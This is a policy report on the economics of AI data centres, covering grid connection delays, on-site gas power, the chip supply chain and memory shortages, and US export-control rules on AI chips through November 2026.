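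The model includes the costs of computing equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. For each country, it averages the case where the site waits for a grid connection and the case where it runs on its own gas turbines or engines until the connection is ready.

The output is the site's life-cycle value, which is the sum of its future cash flows in today's money:

life-cycle value = sum over 12 years of (cash flow in year *t* ÷ 1.06^*t*) + terminal value ÷ 1.06^12

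The 6% rate is roughly a large technology company's cost of capital after inflation. The terminal value is the site's value after twelve years, and equals eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

For the United States, this gives a value of roughly $10 billion, and each year of delay reduces it by about $550 million. The table compares the effect of delay with that of other changes.

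| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

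The estimated median time to get power to a site is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries need two to three years. The ranking by value follows these times closely, with the UAE first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany last.

On these timelines, a typical German project approved in December 2026 would run its first chips in mid-2030. It would reach its full 100 MW in mid-2031, assuming, as in the model, that filling the site takes another year. An American project approved at the same time would be full at the end of 2029. A country with a slow grid can therefore have a large cluster in 2030 only if the project is already well advanced or the government finds a way around the normal process.

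### Why speed is worth more than cheap power

Computing equipment accounts for 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an AI data centre, and it costs about the same everywhere. The model's 100 MW site brings in nearly $200 million a month in revenue when it first reaches full capacity. At the model's American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost about $5.5 million a month even if the site drew all 100 MW around the clock, so one month of early revenue would pay for about three years of power.

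The $550 million loss is much less than a year's revenue because, in the model, a delayed site earns roughly the same money a year later. Nearly all of the loss comes from discounting. At the 6% discount rate, a project worth $10 billion today is worth about $9.43 billion if it starts a year late. That is a loss of $570 million, close to the model's result.

The cost of delay is probably higher for many companies. A cloud company whose capital costs 10% a year would lose about 9% of the site's value. In the model, the owner of a delayed site also buys its chips later, but chips that a company had already bought would lose value in a warehouse. A developer that trains its own models would also fall behind its competitors, a loss that Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss but don't include in the $550 million.

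The assumed price of $10 an hour, however, may overstate the value of the site and of a year of its time. It is close to the price for renting chips on demand, and large customers with multi-year contracts usually pay less.

### How far the model applies to large clusters

The modeled site has 100 MW of power, a tenth of what a large cluster has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the results also hold at 1 GW because most costs rise in proportion to computing equipment. That is reasonable for costs but less so for connection time, since a grid with 100 MW to spare may need new lines and power plants before it can supply 1 GW.

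Most of the American timings come from sites far larger than 100 MW, but they show when the first phase started, which can be long before the last phase starts. A planned 720 MW data centre in Northumberland, England, should start operating in 2030 and reach full size only in 2036, according to its permit filings.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues based their estimate for the United States on 20 projects from Epoch AI's data. Projects with on-site power took 13 months on average, and those on the grid took 25. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, because queues have grown since and the data may over-represent unusually fast projects, and then averaged them to get 24. Evidence for the other countries is thin. The 22-month estimate for the UAE is based largely on a single project, Stargate UAE, which is still under construction. The estimate for a grid connection in India is based mainly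 on two projects by one company.

The estimates for countries outside the United States were made with only moderate to low confidence, and much of the relevant information is private. The two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is well within the margin of error. The 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is much more credible, since Germany is also among the slowest in reported grid queues.

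Small changes in timing reorder the ranking. The United States would come first if its projects took nine months less, but would drop to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada, if they took a year more. A long war in the Gulf would lower the UAE's rank. The model also discounts by whole years, which adds some noise. An extra month of delay can raise a site's value if it moves the chip purchase into the next year.

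The model also assumes that a chip earns the same in every country. Cloud prices for an earlier generation of Nvidia chips are within about 10% of each other in most of the ten countries, but South Korea's are 23% higher. A 5% rise in revenue increases the site's value by about 8.5%, so a lasting 23% premium would more than make up for South Korea's slow grid. The model further assumes that every country can buy as many chips as it needs, but in reality this depends on supply and American export licences.

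### Generating power on site

A developer who can't wait for the grid can generate electricity at the data centre, usually from natural gas. The developer connects the site to a gas pipeline and installs large piston engines or rows of turbines, many of them derived from jet engines. This avoids the grid queue, although the site still needs a gas supply and an air pollution permit. Most operators plan to use on-site generation as their main supply only until the grid connection arrives, then keep the generators as backup.

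SpaceXAI's first Colossus cluster started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines, some of which ran before the company had formal air permits. The company reduced the number of turbines when a 150 MW grid connection came online. At Abilene, the operator applied on 11 January 2025 for a permit for ten turbines, and the Texas regulator granted it eleven days later.

The IEA calculates that on-site power plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. This is because a single gas turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year, while a data centre typically aims to have power at least 99.999% of the time.

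Twenty 50 MW gas turbines could supply a 1 GW site if none ever stopped. If each is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, the site needs 28 turbines, or 1.4 GW, to have at least twenty available 99.999% of the time. At 85% availability, it needs 36. The extra turbines wouldn't protect the site from a fault in the gas pipeline, which would stop all the turbines at once.

AI chips also change their power use faster than a turbine can adjust its output. Spencer and Singh describe a block of training chips whose demand rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A jet-derived turbine needs about five minutes to start and reach full output, so operators add batteries to absorb the swings.

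All this makes on-site power expensive. With turbines available 85% of the time, it costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour in the United States, compared with as little as $60 from the grid in Texas and Louisiana. In Europe, where gas costs more, the range is $190 to $300. This is the main reason nearly all such projects are American, and it makes the on-site case in the Carnegie model much less realistic for Germany than for Texas.

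On-site power can still be worth the extra cost if a site uses it only until the grid connection is ready. At $200 per megawatt-hour, a 100 MW site would spend about $110 million a year more on electricity than at the model's grid price, while starting a year earlier is worth about $550 million. Over the site's life, however, the extra cost would be more than $700 million in the model's terms, which exceeds the value of starting a year earlier. The $200 price assumes the turbines have a long working life, so power from turbines used only briefly would cost more unless the owner can reuse them.

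Buyers now face waits of five years or more for turbines, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold its output through 2028. The leading manufacturers can together make 50 to 60 GW a year. American customers ordered about 54 GW in 2025, and nearly 60% of all orders came from elsewhere, so the world total was around 130 GW. Only about a tenth of the American orders were directly for data centres. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, and fuel cells take only three to four months but cost considerably more.

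Few of the planned on-site power plants are being built. Spencer and Singh used satellite images to track 63 of them, totalling 50 GW. In February 2026, three-quarters of this capacity showed no sign of construction. Another 10% was in site preparation, 11% had visible structures, and about 5% was complete or nearly complete, the same share as a year earlier. The IEA press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes the early stage of many projects to technical and financial hurdles.

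The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants worldwide by 2030. Because some turbines would be spares, these plants would supply 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more positive about on-site power, which they find can save a year or more. They argue that without it American timelines would look more like Germany's. Their figures don't quite support the comparison, because they estimate 30 months for an American site that waits for the grid and 42 months for Germany, averaged across grid and on-site power. Spencer and Singh doubt that on-site power is necessarily faster, given the wait for turbines.

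The two views probably apply to different buyers. Companies that ordered turbines early got them quickly, but a company that orders large ones now may wait as long as it would for a grid connection. On-site gas will therefore probably save less time for sites due in 2029 or 2030 than it did for Colossus and Abilene.

### The United States as a host

Speed is one reason the United States hosts so much AI compute. Amazon had nearly 500 MW running at New Carlisle within 18 months. Each state has its own rules, so a developer can choose one that approves projects quickly, and at least 37 states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025. The country also has its own gas. In 2026, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz temporarily removed nearly 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. According to the IEA, average wholesale electricity prices in the second quarter rose by more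 than 30% year on year in the European Union and Japan but hardly changed in the United States.

Speed and cheap energy can't explain the whole US lead, though. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay is enough to put the United States behind Finland, India and Canada, so the values of sites in these four countries are within about 6% of each other. Yet the United States has around 72% of the world's AI compute. The rest of the lead must come from factors the model holds equal or leaves out, above all that the companies buying most of the chips are American and have large profits to spend.

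The grid is already a constraint. The IEA expects American electricity demand to grow by close to 2% a year until 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, with data centres causing about half of the growth. New power plants and lines take years to connect, so more of the new sites will probably go to states with spare capacity or quick connection procedures. Texas has quick procedures, but it also has a 230 GW connection queue.

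Public opposition grew quickly in 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, shows that companies are building 21 large AI sites in the country, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, so many voters live near one. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

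The elections of 3 November showed widespread opposition to data centres. According to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by the following day, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. On 9 November, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause until June 2027. Memphis, where the first Colossus cluster stands, also has a temporary pause and is working on permanent rules.

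Local data center bans have stopped very little so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the bans are holding up 2.3 GW, while developers expect to bring 38 GW online in 2027. But local opponents also use means other than formal bans. By a count that Spencer and Singh cite, they blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

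The comparison with 2027 is also too reassuring, because most sites due to open that year had their permits before the bans began. On the Carnegie model's timings, a site needs approval by about the end of 2027 to be full by the end of 2030, and earlier if it has to wait for the grid. Pauses that towns adopt now therefore affect the projects of 2029 and 2030. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that local governments have also begun to act before any developer has applied. This makes it harder for developers to find sites.

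State governments could hinder construction more than towns can, since a developer turned away by a town can usually move to the next county. New York has adopted the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres. In August, Aton found governors and legislators elsewhere hesitant to follow, but by September Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed five states that might be next. A pause in a few states would mostly move projects to others. It would reduce total construction nationally only if it included the states where companies now build their largest sites, or if the remaining states ran out of power.

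National policy has mostly favoured construction. The federal government has tried to speed up permits, and its January 2026 tariff of 25% on some chips exempts those for American data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues thought it unlikely to take effect.

Financing may matter as much as politics. Spencer and Singh estimate that the world will need $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. The largest American technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 would use almost all the cash from their operations, and AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Borrowing makes delays riskier, because interest accumulates while a site waits for power and lenders can renegotiate or withdraw.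 Slower grid connections and more cautious lending would therefore worsen each other's effects.

These pressures are more likely to limit US growth than to end the US lead. The three sites that should set records in 2028 are already under construction, so the United States would host several large clusters in 2030 even if no state approved another one. Whether it hosts sites of 5 GW or more by then depends largely on approvals, turbines and loans that developers must secure in the next year or two.

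## How AI chips are made and who gets them

A developer with power for a 1 GW site still has to buy several hundred thousand AI chips. Five companies control the hardest steps in making them: ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Memory has been the scarcest component since 2025. Memory makers sell much of their output years ahead to customers who can commit billions of dollars before delivery, and most governments can't make that kind of commitment.

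### From design to server

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia's chips made up more than 66% of AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. All four companies send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers and cuts the wafers into processors. For the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. These machines use light of very short wavelength to draw features smaller than a virus.

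A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so every leading AI chip carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. The memory makers ship these stacks to TSMC, which mounts them next to the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary circuit boards can't fit enough connections into the space. The industry calls this step advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

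Server makers then put the finished chips on boards and install the boards in racks with networking and cooling. Many companies can do this, so it rarely limits output for long.

| Step | Companies that can do it for leading AI chips | Where the companies are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and a few others | Mostly the United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
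| Processor fabrication | TSMC, for nearly all | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, for nearly all | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Many, including Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro | Taiwan, United States and others |

Huawei's chips come from a separate manufacturing chain in China, because American export controls restrict the company's access to TSMC.

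### Which steps limit output

The slowest production step limits how many AI chips can be made. In 2025, that step changed from packaging to memory. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. Their share fell to 80–85% after TSMC expanded capacity, but by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

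HBM ran short even though new American controls had just stopped sales to Chinese buyers, who had been a large part of the market. Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks in December 2024, before the controls took effect. Demand from American designers was growing because they were making more chips and putting more memory on each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its earlier H200. A designer that doubles both its output and the memory per chip needs four times as much HBM.

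The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM now makes up around two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip. High prices have done little to discourage the largest buyers. If HBM had cost twice as much in 2025, the four designers would have paid roughly $30 billion more, less than a tenth of what the largest technology companies invested that year.

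The IEA expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. SK Hynix thinks the wider memory shortage could continue through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, October 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, since customers who fear a long shortage sign long contracts, and its operating margin has reached 80%. By October, its shares had also lost about half their value since midyear because investors feared AI spending would slow. The IEA's date is a reasonable minimum, but a shortage until 2030 would require spending to hold up for another four years.

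The next shortage may be of processors. Wafer supply was less of a constraint in 2024 and 2025 because the four designers used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. In principle, they could have increased their output ninefold this way without any new factories. They now have less room to do so. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, forecasts that AI chips could take 86% of TSMC's capacity for its 3-nanometre process by 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Epoch AI also counted other processes, but the main AI chip families are all moving to this one.

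Once AI chips fill these production lines, output can grow only through better designs and new factories. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage a year, according to iNews24's report on the company's October earnings call (Park, 2026). Managers said on the call that supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

TSMC is spending $60–64 billion on expansion this year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Factories for an existing process take less time. Zhang of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that a newly announced 3-nanometre plant in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2028, and TSMC's second Arizona plant in the third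 quarter of 2027. The chips available in 2030 will therefore come mostly from factories that TSMC and the memory makers have already built or planned.

### How manufacturers share out scarce chips

Memory makers had allocated much of their 2027 output by August 2026, according to Han (2026) in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*. Bao, who summarised the story for Wallstreetcn, wrote that the makers sign three- to five-year contracts with their largest customers and ask for deposits. They serve cloud and AI companies first, which leaves less for makers of phones and computers. Buyers usually get 60% to 70% of the amount they wanted. Bao added that most of the bargaining takes place in July and August, and that some companies don't know this because those that do keep quiet to protect their own share.

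SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Ate the Memory Market*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that SK Hynix is sold out through 2029 and that Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory. Both accounts could be right if shorter contracts cover the rest of SK Hynix's output, but the company's own figure is more reliable. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines for them.

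TSMC also plans years ahead with its customers and with the cloud companies that buy from them. According to Park, TSMC checks whether the cloud companies have the money, buildings and electricity to use the chips, and it has sent a team to the United States to look at power supply and data-centre construction. It still finds more demand than it can meet.

This supply chain favors the hyperscalers. The IEA estimates that the largest technology companies will invest about $700 billion in 2026, and they buy every year, so a supplier can build a factory around their orders. Google's and Amazon's own chips also give them an alternative to Nvidia. Broadcom, the American company that supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Those TPUs amount to 2 million H100e, enough for about two 1 GW clusters.

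Companies without their own chips can rent them, but they compete with the same buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. By May, rental prices per chip had risen about 30% in the year.

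A typical government is an unattractive customer by these standards, even where American export rules allow the sale. It approves money one year at a time, buys through a public tender, and may not order again for five years. By the time parliament has voted and the tender has closed, other buyers may have taken the next two years' supply. A government also rarely has a powered building ready for the chips, which makes it a risk for a supplier that could sell them elsewhere. Most of this is inferred from how the market works, since manufacturers don't publish their waiting lists.

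Governments can sometimes secure their own chips. A state with a large investment fund can pay deposits as easily as a hyperscaler can. Nvidia has a reason to keep some chips for smaller customers, because several of its biggest customers now design competing products. A few thousand chips for a national research centre are also much easier to get than half a million. If AI spending fell sharply, companies might cancel orders, and governments could buy sooner and for less. But a government that wants a large cluster will usually do better to attract a company that already has chips on order, and to host the cluster without owning it.

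### What the chips for one gigawatt cost

Including its share of the servers, cooling and building, each AI chip needs 2 to 2.5 kW. The number of chips in a 1 GW cluster is then:

1,000,000 kW ÷ (2 to 2.5 kW per chip) = 400,000 to 500,000 chips

OpenAI's data centres provide a check on the computing capacity. They had 1.9 GW of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that they held about 1.7 million H100e. That is about 900,000 H100e per gigawatt, or about two H100e for each chip in the example, a plausible average for a mix of Nvidia's recent models.

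Two existing sites had similar hardware costs. Pilz and colleagues' estimate for the first Colossus implies about $23 billion of hardware per gigawatt. New Carlisle cost about $32 billion per gigawatt including buildings. Computing equipment is usually 70% to 80% of the total, which would be $22–26 billion. A government would probably pay more than either, because Amazon avoided Nvidia's profit margin by using its own chips at New Carlisle, and memory has become more expensive since SpaceXAI bought the chips for Colossus.

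Kenya is a lower-middle-income country whose government planned to spend about 4.3 trillion shillings, or roughly $33 billion, in the 2025–26 financial year. The computing equipment would cost $23 billion, which is 70% of that budget and about what the largest technology companies together invest every twelve days. The complete site would take nearly the whole budget. If the government replaced the chips every four years, as the Carnegie model assumes, it would need to set aside almost $6 billion a year, more than a sixth of the budget, before paying for electricity or staff.

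Mexico and Brazil have budgets more than ten times as large as Kenya's, so they could afford the equipment if they made it a high enough priority, but their problem would be getting the chips. Kenya could more realistically consider a 100 MW site, with about $2.3 billion of equipment. Even that would cost nearly four times as much as the most expensive public machine in Pilz and colleagues' data.

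A 1 GW cluster built in 2030 would probably cost about as much as one built today, if profit margins stay constant, and do several times as much computing. Chips do more computing per dollar every year, but their energy efficiency has improved at about the same rate, so each dollar still buys chips that draw roughly the same amount of power.

### What a disruption in Taiwan would do

TSMC's concentration in Taiwan exposes almost every AI developer to a war, blockade or major earthquake there. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate traces chips through the economy using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A chip shortage can hurt a car factory, for example, even if the factory only buys parts that contain chips. China's higher exposure probably reflects its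 large electronics and manufacturing industries.

Estimates of the damage from a war also put China's losses above those of the United States, though by a smaller margin. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that first-year GDP would fall by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States. It would fall by 23% in South Korea, 14.7% in Japan and 10.9% in the European Union. These figures cover all the effects of a conflict, so they aren't a direct test of Epoch AI's ratio.

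For AI compute alone, the United States has more to lose than China, so the 2.7 ratio is a poor guide to which country's AI companies would suffer more. As of January 2026, 94% of US imports of graphics processors came from Taiwan, according to Chmura, an economic data company. All four leading American designers depend on TSMC. Chinese developers would also lose their supply of foreign chips, including smuggled ones, but Huawei, which makes far fewer chips, could keep producing them as long as it could get memory and equipment.

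Chips that are already running would keep working, so the United States would still host most of the world's compute. But it would lose most of its growth in compute, a serious loss in an industry whose stock of chips tripled in 2025. China could then narrow the gap, though slowly at Huawei's current output. Countries still waiting for their first large order would probably be worst off, because suppliers would have far fewer chips and the same long-standing customers to supply.

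China couldn't solve its own shortage by capturing TSMC's factories. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, argues that an invasion would cut the factories off from essential inputs that the United States and its allies control, so production could not resume under Chinese control. ASML's machines are one example of these inputs.

Moving production out of Taiwan will not be finished by 2030. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but the schedule depends on the market. The plan includes packaging plants, without which wafers made in the US would still have to go elsewhere to become finished AI chips. Over the next several years, the company plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and only five or six elsewhere.

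## How United States export licences decide which countries may buy chips

A buyer with money, electricity and a place in the queue for chips may still need permission from the United States government. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the leading AI chips, and American export law covers these chips even if they never enter the United States. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to send them to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. An American company can therefore build a large cluster in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

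### How American law covers a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs the country's export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Its regulations cover goods leaving the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of American parts. Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some goods that foreign companies make with American technology, even if the goods contain no American parts.

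AI chips meet this test because designers lay out the circuits with American software, and TSMC uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of each chip. The finished chip counts as a direct product of American technology. If it is also fast enough, it stays under American jurisdiction wherever it goes. A Singaporean company that sells a server containing these chips to a Malaysian company may need a licence from the US government, even if neither company does business in the United States.

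Foreign companies have strong reasons to comply. BIS can put an offender on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that cuts a company off from American technology, including the chips it wanted. BIS can also impose fines, and American prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

The regulations measure a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

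If a chip can calculate in several formats, its total processing performance (TPP) is the highest result among them. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. This is more than three times the main threshold for data-centre chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set at 4,800.

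### How a company gets a licence

The company exporting the chips applies for the licence, not the government of the country that wants them. The company first works out whether it needs a licence, which depends on the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the destination, the buyer and the intended use. It also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based, because a buyer in Singapore may be a subsidiary of a company in Beijing.

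If a licence is necessary, the exporter applies online, naming the buyer, the number of chips and their purpose. BIS consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy, and can attach conditions such as security measures or regular reports. The agencies are supposed to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers.

The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the standard of review. Officials presume denial for some destinations and review applications case by case for others. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, applicants had to certify, among other things, that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips.

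Data-centre operators have to help exporters with these checks. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) that the US government expects operators to investigate their own customers in exchange for access to controlled chips. A host government cannot apply for a licence on their behalf, but it can improve their chances by tightening its customs checks or letting American officials inspect sites.

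### The controls of 2022 and 2023

US export controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the controls a landmark in US-China relations.

The original threshold covered only fast chips with fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower links. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS put too much weight on link speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. It also underestimated how much a developer could do with many slower chips.

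In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and extended the controls well beyond China. Exporters now needed licences for several dozen more countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. They also needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, and the controls treat Macau the same way.

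From then on, a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, but it could still rent chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In its last days, the Biden administration replaced this list of restricted destinations with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers.

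| Tier | Countries | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea | No national limit |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Brazil, Singapore and the UAE | About 50,000 H100s per country until the end of 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | China and other countries under an American arms embargo | Presumed denial |

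The national limit was 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. That is about 4% of what a 1 GW cluster holds today. Companies could exceed the limit if BIS approved their security and they accepted other conditions. An approved American company could place up to 7% of its AI compute in any one tier 2 country. For Google, which owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, that would have been 350,000 H100e, less than a third of a 1 GW cluster.

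The 7% allowance would have grown with Google's stock of chips, so the rule could eventually have allowed large clusters in tier 2. But it would have kept the biggest ones in the United States and its closest partners for several years. BIS also planned to control exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful models whose developers kept the weights private.

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and American allies had protested against. The administration promised a replacement but did not publish one.

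The United States instead negotiated with individual governments, most prominently the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in July 2026 that it was easing export controls for the UAE. Case-by-case negotiation suits a country that can offer investment or military cooperation. It is less useful to a small country with little to offer, which could at least have looked up its limit under the Diffusion Rule.

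The unenforced rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters disagreed about which older controls still applied. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world needed a licence. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, noted that the pause in enforcement was narrower than some companies may have assumed.

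### The rule of November 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removed most of the Diffusion Rule. The new rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so BIS applies it while collecting comments until 19 January 2027. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Trump administration's official term for AI is "super intelligence", so the rule hardly uses the term "artificial intelligence".

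BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It also restored the 2023 licence requirements and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of destinations. The table shows who now needs a licence for a leading AI chip, excluding special terms for individual countries.

| Destination | Receiving company based in the United States | Receiving company based in another country without an embargo |
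|---|---|---|
| Most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, India | No | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | No, if the exporter reports the sale | Yes |
| Other countries on the 2023 list, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia | Usually | Usually |
| China and other embargoed countries | Yes | Yes |

A company whose ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country needs a licence in all four cases. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the second row after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order advanced chips through a company in a third country.

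The other main change concerns renting chips. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. No chip crosses a border when a developer in Shanghai logs in to a data centre in Johor, so the developer could legally use chips it was not allowed to buy.

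On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would address this gap by giving BIS explicit power over remote use, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. BIS's rule does not depend on that bill because the rule applies to the chips, not the rental service. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or another embargoed country.

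The licence requirement also covers chips already abroad. Under the regulations, changing how a chip is used counts as a transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer next year will therefore need a licence for chips it installed earlier. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and those that don't will face restrictions on future purchases. BIS exempts recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users.

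### What 12 million TPP means in practice

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can thus provide Chinese companies with at most 757 H100s. Each of Nvidia's recent chips is equivalent to at least two H100s, so fewer than 400 of them would be enough to exceed this limit. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, the computing equipment for 758 H100e needs only about 0.6 MW.

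Colossus 2 holds more than 1,900 times as many H100 equivalents (H100e) as the threshold of 758 H100s. Even the first Colossus, with 200,000 chips in March 2025, was about 260 times the threshold. A training run that took all 200,000 chips 100 days would take 758 H100s about 72 years. BIS has therefore set the threshold far below what a developer needs to train a leading model, and low enough to affect an ordinary business that runs its own AI service on rented chips.

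A company could easily avoid a limit near the size of a frontier cluster by renting at several sites. BIS has partly addressed this by counting linked data centres together. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that data centres count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that train one model together would probably meet this definition.

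Inference is harder to control in this way. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of fifty unconnected data centres and serve users from all of them. It would have 35,000 H100s without exceeding the threshold at any one site. But it would have to deal with fifty operators and would probably attract attention.

### Why hosting is easier than owning

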